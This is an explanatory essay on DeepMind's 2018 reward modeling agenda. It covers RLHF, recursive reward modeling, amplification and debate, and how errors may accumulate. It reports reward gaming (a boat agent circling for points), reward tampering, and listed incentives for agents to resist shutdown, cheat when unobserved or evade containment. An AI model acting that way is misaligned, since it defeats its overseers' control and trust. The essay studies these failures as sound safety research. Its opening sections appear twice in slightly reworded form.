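# DeepMind's 2018 reward modeling agenda: what was adopted, what was tested and what was not

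## What DeepMind proposed in 2018

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system on a task that has no built-in measure of success. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the system toward behavior the model scores highly. Chatbots are the most familiar result. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, call a learned model of human preferences a "core piece" of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that makes large language models easier to use.

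In November 2018, six researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed a long-term research program centered on reward modeling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the method might extend from video games to tasks too complex for any person to judge alone. They also listed obstacles they thought could prevent this.

### Rewards that nobody can write down

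Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps all past actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. In the standard setup, the agent also receives a reward, a single number, at every step. Training adjusts the policy to increase either the average reward or a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less.

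Games suit this arrangement because they have a score. Answering emails, writing software and running a business don't, and the person who wants the work done usually has only an implicit idea of a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to express "the table is clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. The designer could write a rough approximation, but the robot will often satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted.

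The standard example of a badly specified reward function comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent steered a boat in the game Coast Runners, where the aim was to finish the course quickly, but it earned points for hitting targets along the track. It learned to drive in circles in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for hitting targets had changed which policy was optimal, so circling was the best solution to the problem as the designers had posed it.

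Penalizing an agent for anything a person wouldn't do would also rule out good solutions. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compared the circling boat with "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have made and that turned its game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both machines did something a person wouldn't, but only Move 37 served the goal of the task, so a training method has to convey that goal somehow.

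### The training loop

Reward modeling replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. The reward model, typically a neural network, gives behavior a numerical score and learns how to score it from people's feedback. Leike and colleagues describe the setup only in general terms, but they could point to a working example in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a joint project of DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

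In the 2017 version, an untrained policy first produces some more or less random behavior. The software cuts out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. The reward model then trains on all the choices so far. To connect choices with rewards, the researchers assumed that a person's chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the total reward in each:

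$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward model's predictions summed over each clip. If the sums are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the leading clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, so even a very large gap in reward never makes the predicted preference certain.

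An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged yet, so the software cuts new clips, people compare them, and the reward model is updated. Policy training, human comparisons and reward model updates all run in parallel. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but on most of the standard benchmark tasks they relied on contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

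Continuing to collect feedback during training matters a lot. Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering comparisons only at the beginning of training, with a program in place of the human judge. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned part of the true objective from early behavior, and the policy then optimized that part.

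Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open how the user communicates with the agent, and they mention demonstrations, numerical scores and examples of a desired end state as alternatives to comparisons. They note that people are generally bad at giving numerical rewards directly, and that nobody yet knew which form of feedback works best for which kind of task. They would like algorithms that learn to interpret whatever feedback people naturally give, but such an algorithm would have to learn from feedback it can't yet interpret. They suggest starting with well-understood forms such as comparisons and adding others from there.

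### Learning what to do, and learning how

The reward model represents what the agent should achieve, and the policy represents how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues emphasize this separation and list four advantages of it, although they introduce the list as three.

The most practical reason to use a reward model is cost. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and no person can evaluate every moment of it. A reward model can, after learning from human feedback on a sample. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the researchers estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage.

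Separating the reward model from the policy also makes faults easier to diagnose. If an agent misbehaves, either the reward model scored bad behavior highly or the policy failed to find the behavior that the model scored well. These faults need different repairs. A developer can check the reward model on its own by comparing its scores with people's judgments or with a game's real score, as in the Atari results that Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work. Developers can also replace one part and keep the other, for example when someone invents a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

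The fourth advantage concerns the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which of many past actions led to an outcome, such as which moves won a Go match. A user who teaches by demonstration, or by rating single actions, has to know this already. With reward modeling, the user only judges the outcomes, and the algorithm works out which actions led to them. This advantage makes performance beyond the human level conceivable, because a person who can recognize a good result can train an agent to reach it by a route the person would never have found. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example that he can tell from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, though he can't do one himself.

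Leike and colleagues add that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. That's true, but a learned reward model is a neural network too, and people can't read it the way they can read a formula. Leike and colleagues expect it to be easier to interpret than the policy because evaluation is easier than behavior. I don't think that follows automatically. A person may find it easy to judge a backflip while the network that imitates the person's judgment remains opaque.

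## What DeepMind proposed in 2018

Reward modeling is a way to train an AI system on a task that has no built-in measure of success. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the system toward behavior that the model scores highly. Most people have used a chatbot trained this way. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls a learned model of human preferences a "core piece" of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that makes large language models easier to use.

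In November 2018, six researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed a long-term research program centered on reward modeling. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that the method might extend from video games to tasks too complex for any person to judge alone, and listed the obstacles they thought could prevent this.

### Rewards that nobody can write down

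Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action based on all past actions and observations. In the standard setup, the agent also receives a reward at every step, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy to increase either the average reward or a sum in which later rewards count for less.

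Games suit this arrangement because they keep score. Answering emails, writing software and running a business don't come with a score, and the person who wants the work done usually has only an implicit idea of a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to express "the table is clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation is possible, but the robot will often satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted.

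OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a badly specified reward function. An agent steered a boat in the game Coast Runners, where the aim was to finish the course quickly, but it earned points for hitting targets along the track. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for hitting targets had changed which policy was optimal, so circling was the best solution to the problem as the designers had posed it.

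Penalizing an agent for anything a person wouldn't do would also rule out good solutions that people wouldn't find. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compared the circling boat with "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have made and that turned its game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both machines did something a person wouldn't, but only Move 37 served the goal of the task, so a training method has to convey that goal somehow.

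### The training loop

Reward modeling replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. The reward model, typically a neural network, is trained on people's feedback to give behavior a numerical score. Leike and colleagues describe the setup only in general terms, but they could point to a working example in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a joint project of DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

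In the 2017 version, an untrained policy first produces some more or less random behavior. The software cuts out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The reward model then trains on all the choices so far. To connect choices with rewards, the researchers assumed that a person's chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the total reward in each:

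$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward model's predictions, summed over each clip. If the sums are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, so even a very large gap in reward never makes the predicted preference certain.

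An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged yet, so the software cuts new clips, people compare them, and the reward model updates again. All these steps run in parallel. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but for most of the standard benchmark tasks they relied on contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

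The last step of the loop, collecting more feedback, matters a lot. Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering comparisons only at the beginning of training, with a program standing in for the human judge. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played the same volley over and over. The reward model had learned part of the true objective from early behavior, and the policy then optimized that part.

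Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open how the user communicates with the agent. Besides comparisons, they mention demonstrations, numerical scores and examples of a desired end state. They note that people are generally bad at giving numerical rewards directly, and that nobody yet knew which form of feedback works best for which kind of task. They'd like algorithms that learn to interpret whatever feedback people naturally give, but such an algorithm would have to learn from feedback that it can't yet interpret. They suggest starting with well-established forms, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and adding others from there.

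### Learning what to do, and learning how

The reward model represents what the agent should achieve, and the policy represents how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues emphasize this separation. They say there are three advantages but list four.

The most practical reason to use a reward model is cost. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and no person can comment on every moment of it. A reward model can evaluate all of that play after learning from human feedback on a sample. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage.

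The separation also helps developers diagnose misbehavior. Either the reward model scored bad behavior highly or the policy failed to find the behavior that the model scored well, and these faults need different repairs. A developer can check the reward model on its own by comparing its scores with people's judgments, or with a game's real score, as in the Atari results that Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work. A developer can also replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the rest of the system.

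The fourth advantage concerns the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many past actions led to an outcome, such as which moves won a Go match. A user who teaches by demonstration, or by rating single actions, has to know this already. With reward modeling, the user only judges the outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. This makes performance beyond the human level conceivable, because a person who can recognize a good result can train an agent to reach it by a route the person would never have found. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example that he can tell from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, though he can't do one himself.

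Leike and colleagues add that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. That's true, but a learned reward model is hard to understand because it is a neural network too, and people can't read it like a formula. Leike and his co-authors expect it to be easier to interpret than the policy because evaluation is easier than behavior. That doesn't obviously follow, since a network that imitates a person's judgment of a backflip may be hard to interpret even if the person finds the backflip easy to judge.

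Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, doubted that the separation was clearly desirable. He agreed that reward functions often take less human labor to learn than behavior does, and that the design benefits from progress in reinforcement learning without extra work. But he objected that learned rewards often fail to generalize to new situations, and that the design requires people to state goals as reward functions, which they find unintuitive to work with. He suspected that if agents could follow natural language, he wouldn't want it translated into a reward function first.

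### The problem, the aims and the two assumptions

Leike and colleagues define the agent alignment problem with a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" More formally, the problem is a reinforcement learning environment without a reward function, and a solution is a policy whose behavior matches what the user wants. The environment alone can't determine that policy, since two users could want different things from the same agent in the same environment.

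The difficulty of the problem depends partly on the task and on how capable the agent is. An agent that picks music has fewer ways to do damage than one that cleans a room, and a single robot arm can affect less than an agent with a web browser. Greater capability could make the problem harder or easier, because a more capable agent is more likely to surprise its user with unintended behavior but may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.

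Earlier safety research had listed incentives that a badly designed agent might have: to prevent people from switching it off (or to switch itself off), to ignore side effects of its work, to cheat when nobody is watching, to get around containment measures, or to create other agents that might not share the user's goals. Leike and colleagues want reward modeling to deal with all of these at once. They argue that these problems should disappear if the reward model has learned that the user objects to such behavior.

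They back this up with a short existence proof. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If $H$ isn't empty, then there is a reward function whose optimal policy always stays inside $H$. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in $H$. The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists but gives little help in finding one, because anyone who could write down $H$ wouldn't need to learn the function. According to the paper, in practice the reward model must be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and the agent must then come close enough to the behavior that the function rewards.

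DeepMind set three requirements ("desiderata") for a solution. It should be scalable, meaning that it keeps working as agents become superhuman across many domains. A solution that doesn't scale is only a stopgap. It should be economical, because if aligned agents cost more or perform worse than unaligned ones, people have a reason to build the unaligned ones. It should also be pragmatic, meaning that it has to provide enough evidence to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones, but not enough to trust a system completely. The researchers compare this to physics, which can put people on the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces.

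The agenda rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues reason that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well on fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labeled examples. They acknowledge that current models fail on inputs that an adversary has subtly altered and do poorly on data unlike their training data. They consider these weaknesses relevant to the assumption but don't think they contradict it.

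Assumption 2 is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." "Easier" could mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to difficulty in computational complexity theory. The paper gives an exception, which is tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Answering "yes" takes no effort, but checking that answer means working out the question. The paper argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

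Without the first assumption, reward modeling doesn't work at all. Without the second it might still work, but it would lose most of its appeal, since users could no longer train agents on tasks beyond their own ability. Neither assumption specifies how accurate "sufficiently high" is or how many tasks count as "many", so an experiment can support Assumption 2 for backflips without showing whether it holds for legal advice.

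### Five challenges and ten approaches

Most of the paper concerns what could go wrong when people apply reward modeling to harder tasks. Leike and colleagues name five challenges and discuss ten approaches, and they match the two in a chart. Arranged by challenge, it looks like this:

| Challenge | In plain words | Approaches that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | A good reward model may need more human judgments than anyone can afford. | online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
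| Feedback distribution | The reward model is reliable only in situations like those people have judged, and the agent keeps reaching new ones. | online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | The agent gets more reward than the user intended by exploiting a flaw in the process that determines reward. | online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
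| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are so costly that the agent must not make them even once, including while it learns. | off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | Even with a correct reward model, training may produce an agent that behaves differently from what the model rewards. | adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

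Online feedback is the continuing stream of judgments in the loop above. Off-policy feedback covers situations the agent has never been in, so a user can warn it about a bad outcome before it happens. Existing data means records people have already made, including films and prose, used as evidence of what people want. Hierarchical feedback separates levels of judgment, such as a novel's spelling and its plot. Natural language would let users state goals and give feedback in ordinary sentences.

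The other approaches mostly concern how the models work. An agent that uses model-based reinforcement learning plans with its own model of the environment, so the reward model can score a plan before the agent acts on it. A side-constraint blocks an action outright. DeepMind thought this could work better than a penalty, because a large enough later reward can outweigh a penalty. Adversarial training uses an agent to find weaknesses in the reward model and adds what it finds to the training data. Uncertainty estimates show when the reward model's output may be unreliable, so the agent can ask the user or act cautiously. Inductive bias is a model's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another, which its designers can influence.

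Leike and colleagues worry most about reward hacking, which they divide into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits mistakes in what the reward function or model rewards, as the boat did. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the feedback or the code. A better reward model would in principle prevent reward gaming. They write that whether anyone can achieve this in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling."

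The agenda presents the ten approaches only as directions to explore. Online feedback had the most support, because the 2017 team and others had already seen the results of training without it. Some approaches may help with one challenge at the expense of another. For example, adversarial training could close loopholes but require more human judgments than anyone can pay for. Side-constraints also require users to understand which actions might lead to disaster.

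### What kind of paper it is

The paper reports no new experiments. Its two data plots come from earlier Atari work, and it describes its contribution as combining existing safety research into one coherent narrative, with more detail on the obstacles. It calls the direction "shovel-ready" because researchers could immediately start testing it on games whose scores they hide from the agent. Its authors believe this is the most promising path they know of, but say others are worth pursuing in parallel. The paper explicitly warns that success isn't guaranteed and that it shouldn't be read as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. It offers a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales.

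The scope is also narrow, covering one agent and one user. It excludes the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. The authors call these the "preference payload" and don't deny that they matter. In his talk slides, *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) lists the same questions, calls them important, and says he won't discuss them.

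Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong on 20 November 2018, and Wei Dai questioned this boundary in the comments. He asked about the reliability of the user, because people judge well only within a limited range of circumstances and a powerful agent might push its user far outside that range. Leike replied that this was obviously important but out of scope, and that aligning one agent to one user was the hardest technical part. Wei Dai argued that it's hard even to define alignment with a user without some account of when that user's judgment fails. He was willing to accept the restriction as a simpler practice problem if the authors said clearly what would remain unsolved.

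This seems like a gap, and it directly affects Assumption 1. Learning a user's intentions accurately presupposes that the user has settled intentions about the situation. That is probably true for a backflip, but much less likely for the complex, unfamiliar tasks that the research program is ultimately about.

For those tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them judge the next agent's work. A year after the paper came out, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursion was "basically only in the idea stage", while his team had been building prototypes of plain reward modeling for years. He also separated the question of how well a single step of reward modeling works from the question of how errors accumulate when people stack the steps. The stack fails if the single step fails, but showing that a single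 step works well doesn't answer the question about accumulating errors.

The same is true of the rest of the proposal. A method for cutting the number of human judgments might succeed and do nothing about reward hacking. Reward modeling could also meet one of the desiderata without meeting another. If a company adopts it because it makes a better product, that is some evidence that the method is economical. Commercial success with today's tasks can't show whether it is scalable, because that depends on what happens with agents whose work their users can no longer check.

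## Recursive reward modeling as the paper describes it

Reward modeling needs a person who can tell good work from bad. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for tasks where a person might be unable to do this. In their examples, the work may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate computer network. It may involve too many numbers to take in, like the activity inside a neural network, or its effects may appear late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

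### From agent A1 to agent Ak

In step 1, the user trains agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge alone. In each later step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user judge the work of agent $A_k$ during training. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

The assistant and the agent it helps to evaluate learn different tasks. The assistant might look up background information, summarize a large amount of data, explain the other agent's internal workings, or solve a small problem that the user has split off. Leike and colleagues describe the steps as a sequence because that's easier to follow, but they suspect that training all the agents together would work better in practice. The agents could be copies of one model playing different roles.

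The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes a long time because the user has to read all of it. An assistant could summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel because it covers one aspect and requires writing much less text, and most educated people could do it. The user trains the assistant for these jobs by reward modeling too.

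The other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper about them. The assistant acts as a reviewer, checking whether the experiments were correct, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether the result is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues point out that human peer reviewers routinely assess papers they would have struggled to write. The assistant has a harder job here than with the novel, because few people could check an experiment's correctness without some expertise.

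In the Future of Life Institute interview in 2019, Leike used a third example, an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert couldn't understand the whole design, but the expert knows which properties matter, such as speed and heat. For each property, the expert sets up a helper agent, such as one that writes a report on the chip's thermal behavior. If that report is too hard to judge, the expert works out how to evaluate it and sets up more helpers. This continues until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training then starts with the simplest helpers and works up to the chip designer.

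Nobody could run this tree of people and helpers for every action the chip designer takes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* therefore proposes training a single model to predict the evaluation the tree would produce, and using its predictions as the reward.

The user's share of the evaluation shrinks as $k$ grows. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. The user can step in anywhere to teach an employee a job, teach a manager how to evaluate, or instruct the chief executive.

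The list of things to evaluate has to be complete. If the expert never asks whether the chip is affordable to manufacture, the agent may make it faster by making it more expensive. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list while another looks for gaps in it, or that users could judge a list by real-world outcomes. In the interview, Leike expected human experts to write these breakdowns by hand at first, and he thought three to five levels would be enough for many tasks. He expected agents to propose the breakdowns only in the "very, very far future".

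### Plans and objections

Leike and colleagues explain the power of the recursion with an analogy from logic, which they took from the debate proposal discussed below. Plain reward modeling resembles solving the formula

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which means "there is an $x$ that passes the test $\varphi$". The agent proposes the behavior $x$, and the user applies the test. Computer scientists put problems in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even when no quick way of finding one is known. An example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The search may take exponentially long, but anyone can check a finished route at a glance.

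One level of recursion adds a second agent and a second symbol:

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

This means "there is a plan $x$ such that for every objection $y$, the plan survives". The paper's own wording is more abstract, and an anonymous reader in the LessWrong thread under Vika's announcement couldn't see how splitting up a task resembles alternating between "there is" and "for every". Leike answered by describing a game in which one agent proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness. The person decides whether it is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is pass or fail, the planner wins if the plan passes, and otherwise the critic wins.

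The person examines only one objection and relies on the critic to have found the worst. If the critic misses the fatal flaw, a bad plan passes. In the same thread, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, similarly called the analogy loose because real agents don't find the best possible action at each step.

The analogy also fits some assistants better than others. A critic corresponds to the "for every" because it tries to make the plan fail. An assistant that only argued for the plan would correspond to "there is a plan and there is a supporting argument", which is no more powerful than the first formula because one agent could propose both. An assistant that writes a neutral plot summary of a novel doesn't obviously correspond to either.

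Each further level of recursion adds another alternation. Leike and colleagues note that most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are hard to solve but easy to check, and they take this as support for Assumption 2, the claim that evaluation is often easier than production. They also conclude that the method might cover a very wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations. Both conclusions concern formal problems with a judge who never makes a mistake, so they're weak evidence about novels and research papers.

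### Amplification, expert reasoning and debate

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a month earlier in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In that scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and giving each to a copy of the current agent. For example, to compare two designs for a transit system, the person might have copies estimate costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design serves badly. The person combines the answers, and a new agent learns to produce the combined result directly. The process then repeats with the better agent.

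Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can break down real tasks. The agent here learned by imitating the combined answers. The paper also mentions the option of learning a reward function from the person and their assistants and training the agent on that, which is what recursive reward modeling does.

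Recursive reward modeling also differs from amplification, as the 2018 experiments applied it, in that the person breaks down only the evaluation rather than the question itself. The agent can produce the work by any method. The anonymous reader had asked how to fit the sum 1+2+3+4 into the logical formula, with one agent splitting it into smaller sums. Leike replied that splitting the sum this way was a different method, which his paper calls imitating expert reasoning.

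Leike and colleagues illustrate imitating expert reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long the fruit stays in storage. A model learns to reason in the same steps, and developers then improve it, for example by running many copies or searching for inconsistencies. Leike and colleagues say the method aims to produce agents that people can understand and trust better than those from recursive reward modeling. They doubt that it can always compete on cost and performance, since it depends on how good the expert's reasoning is. In recursive reward modeling, users can give feedback on an agent's reasoning as well as its results, but they don't have to.

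*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. If one suggests a vacation in Alaska, the other might suggest Bali. The first then points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's one experiment, debating agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as the judge. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

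In his forum reply, Leike wrote that, compared with debate, his method keeps people more closely involved, isn't limited to text and allows verdicts other than pass or fail. He told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI and Ought, a research organization, mostly worked on systems that answer questions, while his team wanted agents that act in the world.

Debate and recursive reward modeling also differ in how evenly matched their agents are, which matters for safety. Debate needs two opponents of about equal strength. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could tell lies the other can't refute, so they have a model debate a copy of itself. In the basic version of recursive reward modeling, the assistant is the narrower agent from the previous step. That is enough if finding flaws is much easier than creating or hiding them, so the scheme relies on Assumption 2 at every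 level. Leike and colleagues also allow training copies of one agent in opposing roles, which would make the scheme more like debate.

Theorists have also compared the schemes by the problems they could solve with perfect players. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with a fast judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, places recursive reward modeling at NP. He places a version of debate in which debaters can question earlier copies of their opponents at NEXP, a much larger class. The analogy in the 2018 agenda would rank recursive reward modeling higher than NP, with one level of difficulty for each alternation, so its rank depends on how it is idealized. Hubinger adds that the gap might hardly matter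 in practice, because no real model is arbitrarily strong. Assuming unlimited strength was a problem for debate too. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the original framework assumed that the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols that need only a polynomial number.

### What was new

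Given these similarities, Wei Dai asked in the LessWrong thread whether DeepMind's proposal was just a part of Christiano's research agenda. Christiano had already suggested in a post that reward modeling could be applied recursively. Wei Dai said he was glad that more resources would go to the idea, but disappointed because he had hoped for a more promising approach from DeepMind, or at least one whose chances of success didn't depend on the same things.

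Leike replied, "I'm not entirely sure." While his team was developing the idea, they had understood amplification quite differently, as imitating expert reasoning. He had since come to see it as a broad framework that included debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and he wasn't sure what it excluded.

Christiano answered that iterated amplification has two parts. One makes an agent more capable, usually by having copies of it work on pieces of a task, and the other trains an efficient new agent to match the result. The hope is that both parts preserve alignment. He said recursive reward modeling fits this framework, though as he understood it, DeepMind's team had developed the idea mostly independently. He didn't count debate as an instance of amplification, but he and Geoffrey Irving thought the two were so nearly equivalent that probably either both would work or neither would.

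The recursion itself wasn't new in November 2018, and Leike didn't insist that it was. DeepMind added the focus on agents and the detailed list of obstacles. Wei Dai had reason to be disappointed, though. If Christiano was right, funding several of these schemes in parallel protects less against failure than it appears to, because a problem that makes one fail would probably make the others fail too.

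### Whether errors grow

Errors could accumulate when people rely on one agent, $A_1$, to judge another, $A_2$. Leike and colleagues ask whether mistakes by $A_1$ lead to larger ones in the training of $A_2$, or whether the process can correct itself. They suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If people could limit the error, and if reward modeling yields aligned agents, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each later agent is aligned if the one before it is.

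A simple formula shows how much depends on the answer. It is this writer's own illustration and doesn't come from the paper:

$$e_k = b + c \cdot e_{k-1}, \qquad e_1 = b$$

Here $e_k$ is the error at level $k$, $b$ is the new error that each level adds, and $c$ is the share of the previous level's error that carries over. With $b$ = 2%, the results are:

| Carry-over $c$ | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
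|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 4.4% | 14.9% | 52% |

If half of each level's error carries over to the next, the error settles near 4% however many levels there are. If all of it carries over, the error grows by two points per level. If training magnifies the inherited error by a fifth, the agent at level 10 is wrong about half the time. The three cases are close together at level 2, so it would be hard to tell a safe process from a dangerous one in an experiment that stopped there.

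The formula is too optimistic because it treats errors as if they were spread at random. An agent in training tends to find the mistakes that earn it reward, as the circling boat did. A reward model that is wrong about 2% of situations could do a lot of damage if the agent learned to spend its time in them.

Christiano and colleagues measured a similar effect early on, in their amplification experiments. The agent was always somewhat less accurate than the combination it imitated, which was made up of a program and copies of the agent. That combination was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the agent was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers to get one right. The agent still learned the tasks, but the researchers could measure these losses only because a computer could work out the correct answers, which isn't possible for the tasks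 that recursion is supposed to reach.

### What a full test would need

The 2018 paper doesn't specify an experiment that would test the recursion, but its description of the procedure implies five conditions:

1. People train the assistant by reward modeling. Otherwise the experiment doesn't show that the method can supply its own assistants.
2. People judge the work with the assistant's help. If the assistant's verdict replaces theirs, the experiment tests AI feedback.
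3. These judgments train the next agent. People might judge better with help while the agent still learns to exploit the reward model.
4. People can't judge the task well without help. If they can, ordinary reward modeling is enough.
5. Researchers repeat the step and track the error at each level.

Experiments from 2021 to 2024 that gave human judges AI assistance met some of these conditions. In the 2019 interview, Leike said a suitable task is hard to find because it has to be too difficult for people to judge directly but easy enough for current systems to do, requirements he called nearly contradictory. Condition 5 makes the search harder, because researchers can't track errors without some way of knowing the right answer.

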